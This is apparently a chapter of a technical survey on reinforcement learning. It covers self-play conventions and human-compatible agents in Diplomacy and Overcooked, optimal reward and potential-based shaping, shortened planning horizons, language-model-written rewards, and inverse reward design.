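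In their traffic game, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and a driver scored badly when placed in a group with the opposite habit. Adding two observations of each of the destination group's ten drivers to self-play was enough to make training settle on that group's side. Imitating those 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

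The imitation term also helped where self-play gets stuck at a poor equilibrium. In a grid Stag Hunt, no pair trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt. Lerer and Peysakhovich created hunting partners by changing the payoffs, then used observations of those partners to train new agents on the original payoffs. With enough observations, the new agents often learned to hunt. When paired with the hunters, they earned more than two ordinary agents did together.

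A theorem may explain why a few observations can matter so much. It covers two-player games in which a player who moves closer to a convention gives the other a reason to do the same. If the players start from random policies and take turns choosing their best replies, copying observed actions into the starting policies never shrinks the observed convention's basin of attraction (the set of starting policies that lead to it), and some observations enlarge it.

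The experiments instead kept the imitation term throughout training, which could in principle create false conventions. If five players score by matching each other and the designer forces one of them to choose A, the other four can still settle on B. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw no sign of this in their games. But their test partners were trained agents that had settled on a single convention, and human groups may be less uniform.

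### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players move at the same time. To take a defended position, a unit usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. The supporting order must match the move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages, so they must guess each other's intentions from the moves. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of those squares across all players. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3% each.

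In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. Self-play suits that version because one player's gain is the other's loss, and an equilibrium strategy in a balanced game of this type does not lose on average to any opponent. That guarantee does not extend to the seven-player game, where players must cooperate with some rivals to make progress against others.

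The table shows the results when one agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games. The "human start" agent used much the same learning method as DORA but began with networks trained on human games.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% or 3.2% |
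| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |

SearchBot does far worse among DORAs than DORA does among SearchBots, so DORA is not simply weak. Each agent does badly in a group whose habits differ from its own. This happens even between two DORA runs that differ only in their random seed. More self-play would not obviously help, because the score does not distinguish human habits from the alternatives.

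### A penalty for departing from human play

The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, altered the objective. They first trained a network to imitate human players, using about 46,000 online games. Call its policy τ. On each turn, a player with policy π then maximises

expected score − λD(π‖τ), where D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)].

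The divergence D is zero when π is identical to the human policy τ and grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a)exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score after action a. When τ is uniform, this is the formula for high-entropy training in the previous section, so the penalty acts like an entropy bonus, except that it favours policies close to human play instead of random play.

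Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, although B is worth 0.02 more. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B 12% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.01 it chooses B 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.0001 practically always. A large λ reproduces human habits, including the mistakes, while a small one does little more than steer the player away from moves that people almost never make.

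Bakhtin and colleagues draw λ from a set of values, treating the players as a mixture of types, some closer to the imitation model than others. Training starts from the imitation networks and proceeds by self-play. On each turn, the program lists plausible actions for every player, looks one move ahead and searches for an equilibrium of the penalised game. One network learns to propose the actions found by this search, and another learns to predict the scores that follow.

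The resulting agent, Diplodocus, came in two versions. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. When playing, both assumed that the other players might have a λ as high as 0.1, but after the first turn they used 0.0001 for their own moves, so the penalty hardly restrained those moves. It mainly affected what the agent learned to expect from others and the positions it practised in.

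Starting from human-trained networks did not by itself keep an agent's predictions of human moves accurate. An agent called DNVI also started this way, but it trained without the penalty and its predictions got worse as training went on. Diplodocus-High kept its predictions accurate while its score rose. Adding the penalty only during play, to networks trained purely by imitation, brought little improvement.

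### Two hundred games with people

The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. The table also gives scores from a separate test in which each agent played among a mix of other programs. BRBot trained on the plain score, but against copies of the imitation model.

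| Agent | Training | Among programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalised score | 28% | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalised score | 29% | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Plain score, human-like opponents | 18% | 23% ± 4 |
| DNVI | Plain score, human start | 15% | – |
| DORA | Plain score, no human data | 13% | 13% ± 3 |

Both versions of Diplodocus outscored every person who played more than two games. In a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions, they ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. BRBot ranked sixth and DORA ranked 32nd.

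With DORA as the ordinary learner, Δ for Diplodocus-High in games with people is 14 points, nearly three times its standard error. But BRBot achieved 10 of those points without a penalty, by training against human-like opponents. The remaining 4 points are well within the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament alone does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The gap between the two was wider in games among programs, at 10 or 11 points, but five of the eight programs in the baseline population used the same penalised search as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

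Three expert players also reviewed anonymised games. Each named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak.

Dizdarević and colleagues' human proxies for Hanabi relied on a similar penalty, but there it shaped the test partners and not the learner.

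### A pool of ordinary partners

Human data is expensive to collect, and a small amount may not capture how people vary. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced Overcooked as a test of how well agents coordinate with people, and found that agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of a human player. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with a varied set of artificial partners could work better than training with a model of human play.

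The Fictitious Co-Play method does not change any agent's objective. It first trains 32 self-play agents with different seeds and saves each one at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. It then freezes these agents and trains a new learner with them as partners, using the ordinary game reward. The partners have different conventions because their seeds differ, and including the earlier stages varies their skill.

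The skill of the training partners mattered a great deal. When the learner played with a model of a human player, the team averaged 10.6 deliveries per game if some of the learner's training partners had not been fully trained, but only 4.7 if all of them had. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher on average than agents trained by self-play or with a cloned human player, and participants preferred them. The comparison with cloning is limited because the human data came from only five games in each kitchen, and half of it went into the model used for testing.

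Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their training partners, which are trained on a task's reward function, may prepare the learner badly for people who approach the task differently from what that reward implies.

### Partners who prefer tomatoes

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows this limit in a game kitchen. Players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far from the pot, so onion soup earns more per game. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook onions. When the resulting learner played with someone who preferred tomatoes, it kept adding onions to their pot and produced worthless mixed soups.

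Hidden-Utility Self-Play changes the partners' reward but not the learner's. Each partner maximises a weighted sum of event counts, such as tomatoes picked up or soups delivered, with randomly chosen weights that the learner never sees. The designer keeps the partners whose behaviour differs most, adds an equal number trained on the game reward, and then trains the final learner on the game reward, with all of these partners.

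Yu and colleagues proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. A reward that is always zero is enough, because it gives the partner no reason to prefer one policy to another. The theorem is therefore little evidence that a random search will find preferences like people's, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

The table gives average rewards with scripted partners that were not in the training pool. MEP is a version of Fictitious Co-Play that also rewards variety among the partners. All three methods used pools of 36 partners.

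| Kitchen | Scripted partner | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in the pot | 15.6 | 20.1 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Alternates tomatoes and deliveries | 177.9 | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 121.2 |
| Many Orders | Alternates tomatoes and deliveries | 329.1 | 328.1 | 324.5 |

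The very large gain in the first row comes from a partner that does little except the one thing the other learners had never seen. The researchers chose both the scripts and the events that made up the hidden rewards, so a match between them is not surprising.

Tests with 60 people gave smaller and less consistent gains. After free play, participants ranked the new agents as the most helpful. When asked to score as highly as possible, participants did about equally well with every method in two simple kitchens and better with Hidden-Utility Self-Play in Counter Circuit. In Many Orders, teams with the new agent averaged 382.5, compared with 316.8 for Fictitious Co-Play, because the new agent used a pot that the other agents neglected. In Distant Tomato, people who chose to cook onions scored about the same with both methods (340.3 and 343.7).

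Unusual partners alone are not enough, either. A learner whose training partners had all been trained on hidden rewards did worse with models of human players in Counter Circuit, though about as well in two simpler kitchens.

### Hostile partners that must stay rational

Randomly chosen goals may miss a learner's particular weaknesses. A designer can look for them by rewarding a partner for making the learner score badly. This is ordinary competition in a two-player game where the players have opposed interests, but in a cooperative game the partner can wreck the task, and the learner gains nothing from the practice.

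*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring the hostile partner's policy to be a best reply to at least one policy the learner could play. Suppose two players each score 1 if they both go left or both go right, and 0 if they go different ways. The partner also has a third move that gives both players −1. An unrestricted hostile partner always makes the third move. Under the restriction it cannot, because that move is never a best reply. It can still go left when the learner goes right, so the learner can discover that its habit of going right is too rigid.

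To enforce the restriction, the method gives the hostile partner another agent to train with, called a manipulator. The partner trains only to maximise its own game reward with the manipulator. The manipulator chooses its moves so that learning to cooperate with it gives the partner habits that clash with the learner's. The designer discards the manipulator after training.

Two earlier methods reward agents for scoring well with themselves and badly with each other. In a small kitchen called Cramped Room, their agents averaged between 220 and 240 in self-play but no more than 2 in cross-play. They had learned to block their partner by standing in front of the plates, so the low cross-play scores were not evidence of different conventions. Agents trained with the new method scored 240 in both, so there are apparently few incompatible ways of working in this kitchen.

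Such partners can still be useful for training, despite the blocking in one kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, one of the earlier methods, and reports that CoMeDi agents scored higher with people in an Overcooked study than an expert human partner did.

Lauffer and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. In a kitchen where one cook must pass ingredients to the other, self-play agents trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 could not work at all with self-play agents trained with a coefficient of 0.05. Agents trained with the new method did almost perfectly with every partner. In two kitchens that were more complicated, these agents did much better in cross-play than self-play agents with either coefficient.

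How well the method protects a learner depends on the hostile partner's goal. In a game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour, ordinary self-play agents earned 0.98 in training but 0.16 with a rational partner trained to expose their weaknesses. Agents trained to keep their habits distinct from one another's did little better, at 0.25. A third group practised with partners rewarded for finding situations where another agent would have outperformed the learner. This group earned 0.93 in training and 0.84 under attack, though the attackers pursued the same kind of goal as the practice partners.

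### One partner in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the environment rather than the rewards or the choice of partner. They trained agents in ordinary self-play but generated a new kitchen for each game. None of the five standard Overcooked kitchens appeared in training.

Even so, these agents did better with separately trained partners in the standard kitchens than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. In 100 other kitchens that no agent had seen, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero. Agents that practise in many kitchens have to learn how soup is made, because they can't rely on a fixed sequence of steps and turns as an agent trained in only one kitchen can.

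Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens. They scored higher with the agents trained in many kitchens than with Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than with E3T agents, which had the advantage of training in the test kitchens. E3T is a self-play method that mixes random actions into the partner's policy and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. The agents trained in many kitchens collided with people less often, and participants rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person may lower the score when that person's plan is poor.

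Another 100 million training steps in a single standard kitchen improved cross-play there but made the agents worse in new kitchens.

### Do altered rewards add anything to variety?

Training with partners that had altered rewards clearly improved performance in Distant Tomato. The pools were the same size, so the gain did not come from having more partners. New seeds and early snapshots vary how partners pursue the game reward and how skilfully, but every partner in the ordinary pool had ended up cooking onions. Changing the partners' rewards produced behaviour the pool would otherwise have lacked. In Coordination Ring, where ordinary partners already behaved much as the test partners did, the altered rewards added little. This evidence suggests that altered rewards help by adding variety to the pool.

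Unlike imitation, training with a varied pool of partners helps only if the learner can work out early enough in the game which kind of partner it has. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested agents in a game in which a speaker names one of three landmarks using 20 symbols, which allows 6,840 different codes. A listener trained on thousands of codes would still have to learn each new speaker's code during play, whereas a modest number of observations was enough to teach a listener the right code in advance. Diplomacy may be similar, since a failed alliance can make a player lose before the other players' habits become clear. But none of the agents in the Diplomacy tournament had trained against a varied pool of self-play partners, so the tournament does not show how much such a pool would have narrowed the gap.

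In Overcooked, the results from many kitchens, like those from varied starting positions, suggest that narrow practice causes much of the trouble with unfamiliar partners. The many-kitchen results leave the tomato problem open because the generated kitchens used onions as their ingredient and the comparison did not include Hidden-Utility Self-Play. A direct test would train two learners across many kitchens that stock both onions and tomatoes, one with ordinary partners and one with partners that have their own preferences, and then pair each learner with people who like tomatoes.

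## Rewards and time horizons chosen for a limited learner

Altering the training reward can help even when a learner acts alone, with no partner to influence or convention to match. The learner may have too little time, memory or data to do well on the original objective, and a different reward can partly compensate for these limits. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) precisely defines the search for such a reward.

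### The optimal reward problem

Take a particular learner, a set of rewards it could train on, a distribution over environments, and a measure F that scores everything the learner does during its lifetime. The optimal reward is

r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h),

where h is the learner's whole history when it learns from r in an environment drawn from the distribution. Singh and colleagues had evolution in mind, with F as an animal's fitness and r as the hunger or curiosity it inherits, but the definition suits a designer equally well. The answer depends on the learner as much as on the task, so the best reward for one learner may be a poor one for another.

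In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid divided by walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between lifetimes. Each meal added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink.

The animal estimated the value of each action by Q-learning, and its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards. For each one they also searched for the best learning rate and the best amount of random exploration, so the original objective did not lose for want of tuning. This reward scored highest:

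| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many rewards beat the best one that depended on hunger alone, and all of them penalized thirst when the animal was hungry. Fitness peaked when the penalty for thirst was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value helped. Under some rewards the animal was not thirsty far more of the time, but it ate too rarely.

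Q-learning would eventually find the best policy even if the animal were rewarded only for eating. The thirst penalty helped because it let the animal learn the value of water early, and fitness was the number of meals eaten over the animal's life, so meals missed while learning lowered it.

A second experiment shows the time saving more clearly. Food came in boxes, which were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box mildly attractive in itself. Animals with this reward practised on empty boxes and ate at a nearly steady rate as soon as food appeared, while animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

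Each animal was new to its surroundings, but Singh and colleagues had chosen the reward for its performance on the same distribution of environments. Food and water can be placed in two different corners in only twelve ways. Every lifetime in the search also included the change halfway through the box experiment.

### Why an unlimited learner has nothing to gain

Sorg and colleagues found that their short-sighted bird ate more worms when it received a bonus for actions it had not taken recently, and they argued that such gains come from the learner's limits. An unlimited learner could already follow any policy that an altered reward might produce, so the original reward is enough, by the inequality for perfect training.

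They conjectured that in many environments, the best limited learner with a well-chosen reward beats the best limited learner with the original one. Their results for planning depth fit this. No altered reward helped the bird that could plan the full eight steps, or a bird that did not plan at all and so acted randomly whatever its reward. At depths in between, a good reward sometimes helped as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

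Planning further ahead does not fix every limitation. In another experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead, but it could not see a worm until it reached it and could not remember where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate fewer than 0.01 per 1,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate 6. Adding the bonus for actions it had not taken recently raised this to 74.5. The bonus only partly made up for the missing memory, since a bird that kept track of the places it had searched ate 115.3.

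Searching through thousands of rewards takes a lot of computation. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the search with small adjustments to the reward during the learner's lifetime.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The bonuses that helped the limited birds could mislead a better learner, and badly chosen ones mislead almost any learner. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for heading towards its goal but received no penalty for heading away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

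Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs at least as much.

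Suppose a task has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. From A, the learner can stay or move to B. From B, it can return to A or finish, which ends the episode and gives the task's only reward, 10. To draw the learner towards B, a designer could add a reward of 3 for every move from A to B, or could set potentials of Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3, with a potential of zero once the episode ends. The table gives the discounted return from each action if the learner acts optimally afterwards.

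| Action | Original reward | Plain bonus of 3 | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A: stay | 8.1 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| At A: move to B | 9.0 | 15.8 | 9.0 |
| At B: return to A | 8.1 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
| At B: finish | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

With the plain bonus, the learner's best strategy is to move back and forth between A and B forever. The potential-based bonus adds 2.7 to the reward for moving to B and subtracts 3 for returning to A. These cancel exactly after discounting, so the learner gains nothing from a round trip.

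The same cancellation happens on any route. The return gains each state's potential when the learner arrives and loses it when the learner leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains. The value of every action at B therefore falls by the same 3 points, and finishing is still the better choice. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of alteration, apart from rescaling the rewards, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

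Shaping cannot improve the policy that perfect training finds, but it can help a learner find that policy sooner. Under the original reward, a learner that has never finished the task has no reason to prefer B to A, while the potential-based bonus gives the learner one on its first move.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, here 9 for A and 10 for B. Correct actions then earn 0, while staying at A earns −0.9 and returning from B earns −1.9, so a learner that considered only its next reward would always act correctly. A designer who knew these values would have little need for training, so in practice the potential is a guess. In a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

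Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping does little for some algorithms. In Q-learning, it has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. In policy-gradient learning, it changes the return by an amount that depends only on the learner's current state. This favours no action, so the average update stays the same, though individual updates can become noisier. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because it favours no action, and for the same reason it cannot correct a flaw in the learning algorithm.

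Gupta and colleagues' alternative revisits the optimal reward problem. The designer supplies an extra reward as a hint, and an outer search learns how to combine it with the original reward. The search judges each combination by how much of the original reward the resulting policy earns, and it can reduce a harmful hint's weight to zero. Gupta and colleagues report good policies even with poor hints. The search also chooses the learner's discount factor, with a bias toward small values to favour rewards that give prompt feedback.

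### Planning less far ahead than the score requires

Lowering the discount factor changes the objective without changing the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for 82% of its value, but with 0.9 it counts for only 12%. One might expect a designer who evaluates a policy with a discount factor of 0.99 to plan with 0.99 too, unless computing time is short.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that a shorter planning horizon can give a better policy even when computing time is unlimited. Their planner estimates how the environment works by counting what followed each action in a set of data, then finds the best policy for this estimated model. The model corresponds to the training setting and the real environment to the test setting, so good planning guarantees a high score only in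 the model.

An invented example shows how a long horizon can lead a planner with little data to choose the worse action. One action gives an immediate reward of 1. A gamble gives a reward of 10 after ten steps if it succeeds, which it does 5% of the time, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth only 0.45. The planner has seen the gamble tried twice. In about one data set in ten, at least one attempt succeeded, and the planner estimates the chance of success at 50% or more. With a discount factor of 0.99, it then values the gamble at 4.5 or more and takes it. With a discount factor of 0.7, it values even a certain success at only 0.28 and takes the immediate reward.

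A shorter horizon keeps a planner from acting on overestimated future rewards, but it also makes the planner pass up real ones. If the gamble really succeeded half the time, the short-sighted planner would still refuse it and lose 3.5 points.

Jiang and colleagues' bound puts both effects in one expression. Let γ_eval be the discount factor for scoring, γ the one for planning, R the largest possible reward and n the number of times the data show each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most

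R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN_γ/δ) / 2n],

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and N_γ a count of policies. The bound assumes that rewards are never negative and that the planner knows them, though a second version drops the requirement that it know them.

The first term is the bias from looking less far ahead, which more data does not reduce. It equals R times the difference between 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ), the most reward that a short-sighted planner could overlook. With γ_eval = 0.99, the bias is 99R at γ = 0, where the planner considers only the next reward, 90R at γ = 0.9, and zero at γ = 0.99.

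The second term is the error from fitting a model to limited data. Its square root shrinks as n grows. The factor in front grows steeply with γ, partly because more reward can be lost over a long horizon and partly because the model's errors accumulate from step to step. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this factor by 100.

N_γ is the number of policies that could be best under some possible model, given the rewards. If γ is zero, there is only one (barring ties), which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidate policies, a bad one is more likely to look best by luck.

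The two terms pull in opposite directions, so an intermediate γ is often best. If N_γ stays fixed at 1,024 and δ is 0.05, the bound for 10 states and 2 actions is lowest when

1/(1 − γ) = ¼√(2n/13.6),

provided this gives a γ between 0 and γ_eval. Four times as much data therefore doubles the best horizon. With 1,000 observations of each action in each state, the best γ is about 0.67, and with 10,000 it is about 0.90.

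### How the best horizon grows with data

Choosing the planning discount by the bound gives values that are far too low. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions and scored every policy with a discount of 0.99. For each environment, they drew data sets of 5 to 50 ten-step runs. The largest sets contained about 25 samples of each action in each state on average, and even with that much data, the bound gives a discount of zero, which means not looking ahead at all. In the experiment, the best planning discount was well above zero. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual environment, but its average stayed below about 0.65.

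In a related test, planning with a higher discount factor always improved the score in the estimated model, so a designer using only that score would always have chosen the longest horizon. In the real environment, raising the discount factor first improved the score and then made it worse, as happens when a learner fits its training data too closely.

The pattern also appeared when the planner had an accurate simulator but could not explore it fully. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, Jiang and colleagues fixed the number of simulated runs per decision at 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 and varied how many steps each run lasted. The robot always earned the most reward when the runs were of intermediate length, and the best length increased with the number of runs.

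The best discount varied with the amount of data, and a designer has to choose one without access to the true environment. To choose one, Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned on two and scored the resulting policy on a model built from the third. The discounts chosen this way performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount at each data size. The method can still mislead, because a model built from a small sample contains too little randomness and can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

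A short horizon also causes less loss in some environments than the first term allows. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified features of the rewards and of the transitions between states that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

### Where a lower discount works badly

Lowering the discount reduces the weight on distant rewards, but it can also be described as assuming that the agent sometimes jumps to a random state, which exposes a weakness. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates planning with a discount of (1 − ε)γ to planning with γ in a world where the agent has a probability ε of making such a jump at every step. The jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. For example, planning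 with a discount of 0.9 is equivalent to planning with 0.99 and assuming a 9% chance of a random jump at each step.

That 9% applies everywhere, however much data the planner has on an action. The assumption carries the weight of one imaginary observation if the planner has tried the action 10 times, and of 100 if it has tried it 1,000 times. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that a lower discount acts like a prior that is stronger where there is more data. This is backwards, because well-tested actions need the least correction.

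The problem should be worst when the data are uneven, as they usually are when a learner collects its own. Consistent with this, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a lower discount helped more when the data covered the states almost evenly. It also helped more when data were scarce, or when the environment moved so slowly between its states that a short sample missed much of it. An ordinary penalty on large values in the learner's estimates behaved in much the same way, and combining the two could work considerably better than either alone.

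Designers can also adjust the correction to how much the planner knows. They can add the same small number of imaginary observations to the data for every action, so that real data soon outweigh them. They can also vary the planning horizon. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns to estimate its model's error around each state and plans less far ahead where the error is large. Its policies improved faster than those of the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

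### Giving a chosen reward to a new learner

Most of these rewards and horizons suit the environment where the designer chose them. Sorg and colleagues ran a small test of whether a reward also works elsewhere. They put their bird in two environments that its model could not represent. In the first, the bird could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. In the second, a fan blew it away from the worm, and its model could not link the wind to the worm's position. In both environments, the bird did best by taking a longer route.

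The altered reward combined a reward for eating worms with a penalty for going where the model had recently made errors and a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights for each environment, then swapped the weights between environments. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Worms only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
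| Tuned for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Tuned for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best policy that takes the long way round | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The swapped rewards worked almost as well as the matched ones, but the two environments are similar, since each contains one confusing spot that the bird can walk around. If the only path to the worm led through that spot, the same penalty could keep the bird from eating.

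Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced hand-chosen ingredients with a neural network that produced the reward from the learner's entire history within its lifetime. Each lifetime started with a random policy, which learned from the network's reward alone. The researchers adjusted the network to increase the original reward the learner collected over the whole lifetime. In one task, the learner had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. A useful reward in this task encourages the learner to visit new places until it finds the goal, and then to return to it.

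The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of learner and in environments with changed dynamics, where methods that transfer a policy did not generalise well. For example, if someone swaps the controls for left and right, a policy that has learned to press "left" moves the agent away from the goal. A reward for reaching the goal is still correct, so a new learner can use it to work out the new controls.

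That takes further training, so this is a weaker kind of transfer than zero-shot coordination requires. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge stored in a reward affects behaviour more slowly than knowledge stored in a policy. Their comparisons with learners that start from scratch on the original reward give the learned reward an advantage, because it draws on many earlier lifetimes. The comparison with transferred policies is fairer, since those policies draw on earlier experience too.

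Sometimes a designer has to find a new reward because the original objective does not break down into rewards for single steps. For example, an investor may judge a strategy by its return relative to its risk, which cannot be written as a sum of daily rewards. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) describes a method that alternates between fitting a reward to such a measure and training a policy on that reward. The method outperformed the winning entry from a 2020 autonomous driving competition.

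### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write candidate rewards as code. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) define the problem almost as Singh and colleagues did, as a search for the reward that trains the highest-scoring learner. They build on EUREKA, a system that gives a language model the environment's source code and repeatedly improves the most promising rewards. EUREKA's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of its tasks, but EUREKA needs a person to supply the measure of success.

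Cardenoso and Caarls' system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the task and has language models devise both the rewards and the measure used to judge them. It matched or beat EUREKA with less prior information, and low-cost language models sometimes found rewards as good as those from larger ones. Devising the measure automatically adds the risk that it will leave out something the designer cares about, in which case the search will favour rewards that leave it out too.

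The typical reward that LEARN-Opt produced was a failure, and finding a good one took several runs of the whole search. The best of many candidates scores well partly by luck, so before trusting it, a designer should check its score by retraining with it on new random seeds. This check is weak evidence about new settings, because the machine, task and physics stay the same. Sorg and colleagues' swap between two small grids was a better test of how a reward performs in a new setting.

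## Unseen terrain, game levels and image domains

The altered rewards in the previous section compensated for the learner's limits, but designers have limits too. They write a reward for the situations they have in mind, and the learner may later encounter terrain, game levels or image styles that nobody anticipated.

### A reward written without lava in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths. Her reward adds up a weight for each cell the robot crosses, and she never considers what weight lava should have. Because the terrain she has in mind contains no lava, any weight on lava would produce the same behaviour there.

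The original objective is what Alice wants, which includes avoiding lava. A robot that follows her written reward literally therefore already has an altered objective, but the difference has no effect until lava appears.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true standards:

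P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV).

Here V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. No training route crosses lava, so V is the same whatever the true weight on lava is. The robot therefore learns about grass and dirt from the written reward, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

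In an invented example, each dirt cell has a weight of −1, and the written reward gives lava a weight of 0 because Alice left it out. The straight route to the target crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, while a detour crosses eight dirt cells. The robot thinks the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10.

| True weight on lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
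| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average reward over its beliefs does too, because the good and bad possibilities cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, so it takes the detour around the lava.

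Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every value of a feature can change which route looks safest. In preliminary tests, measuring features relative to their average in training gave the best results. Routes that resembled the training routes then counted as safe.

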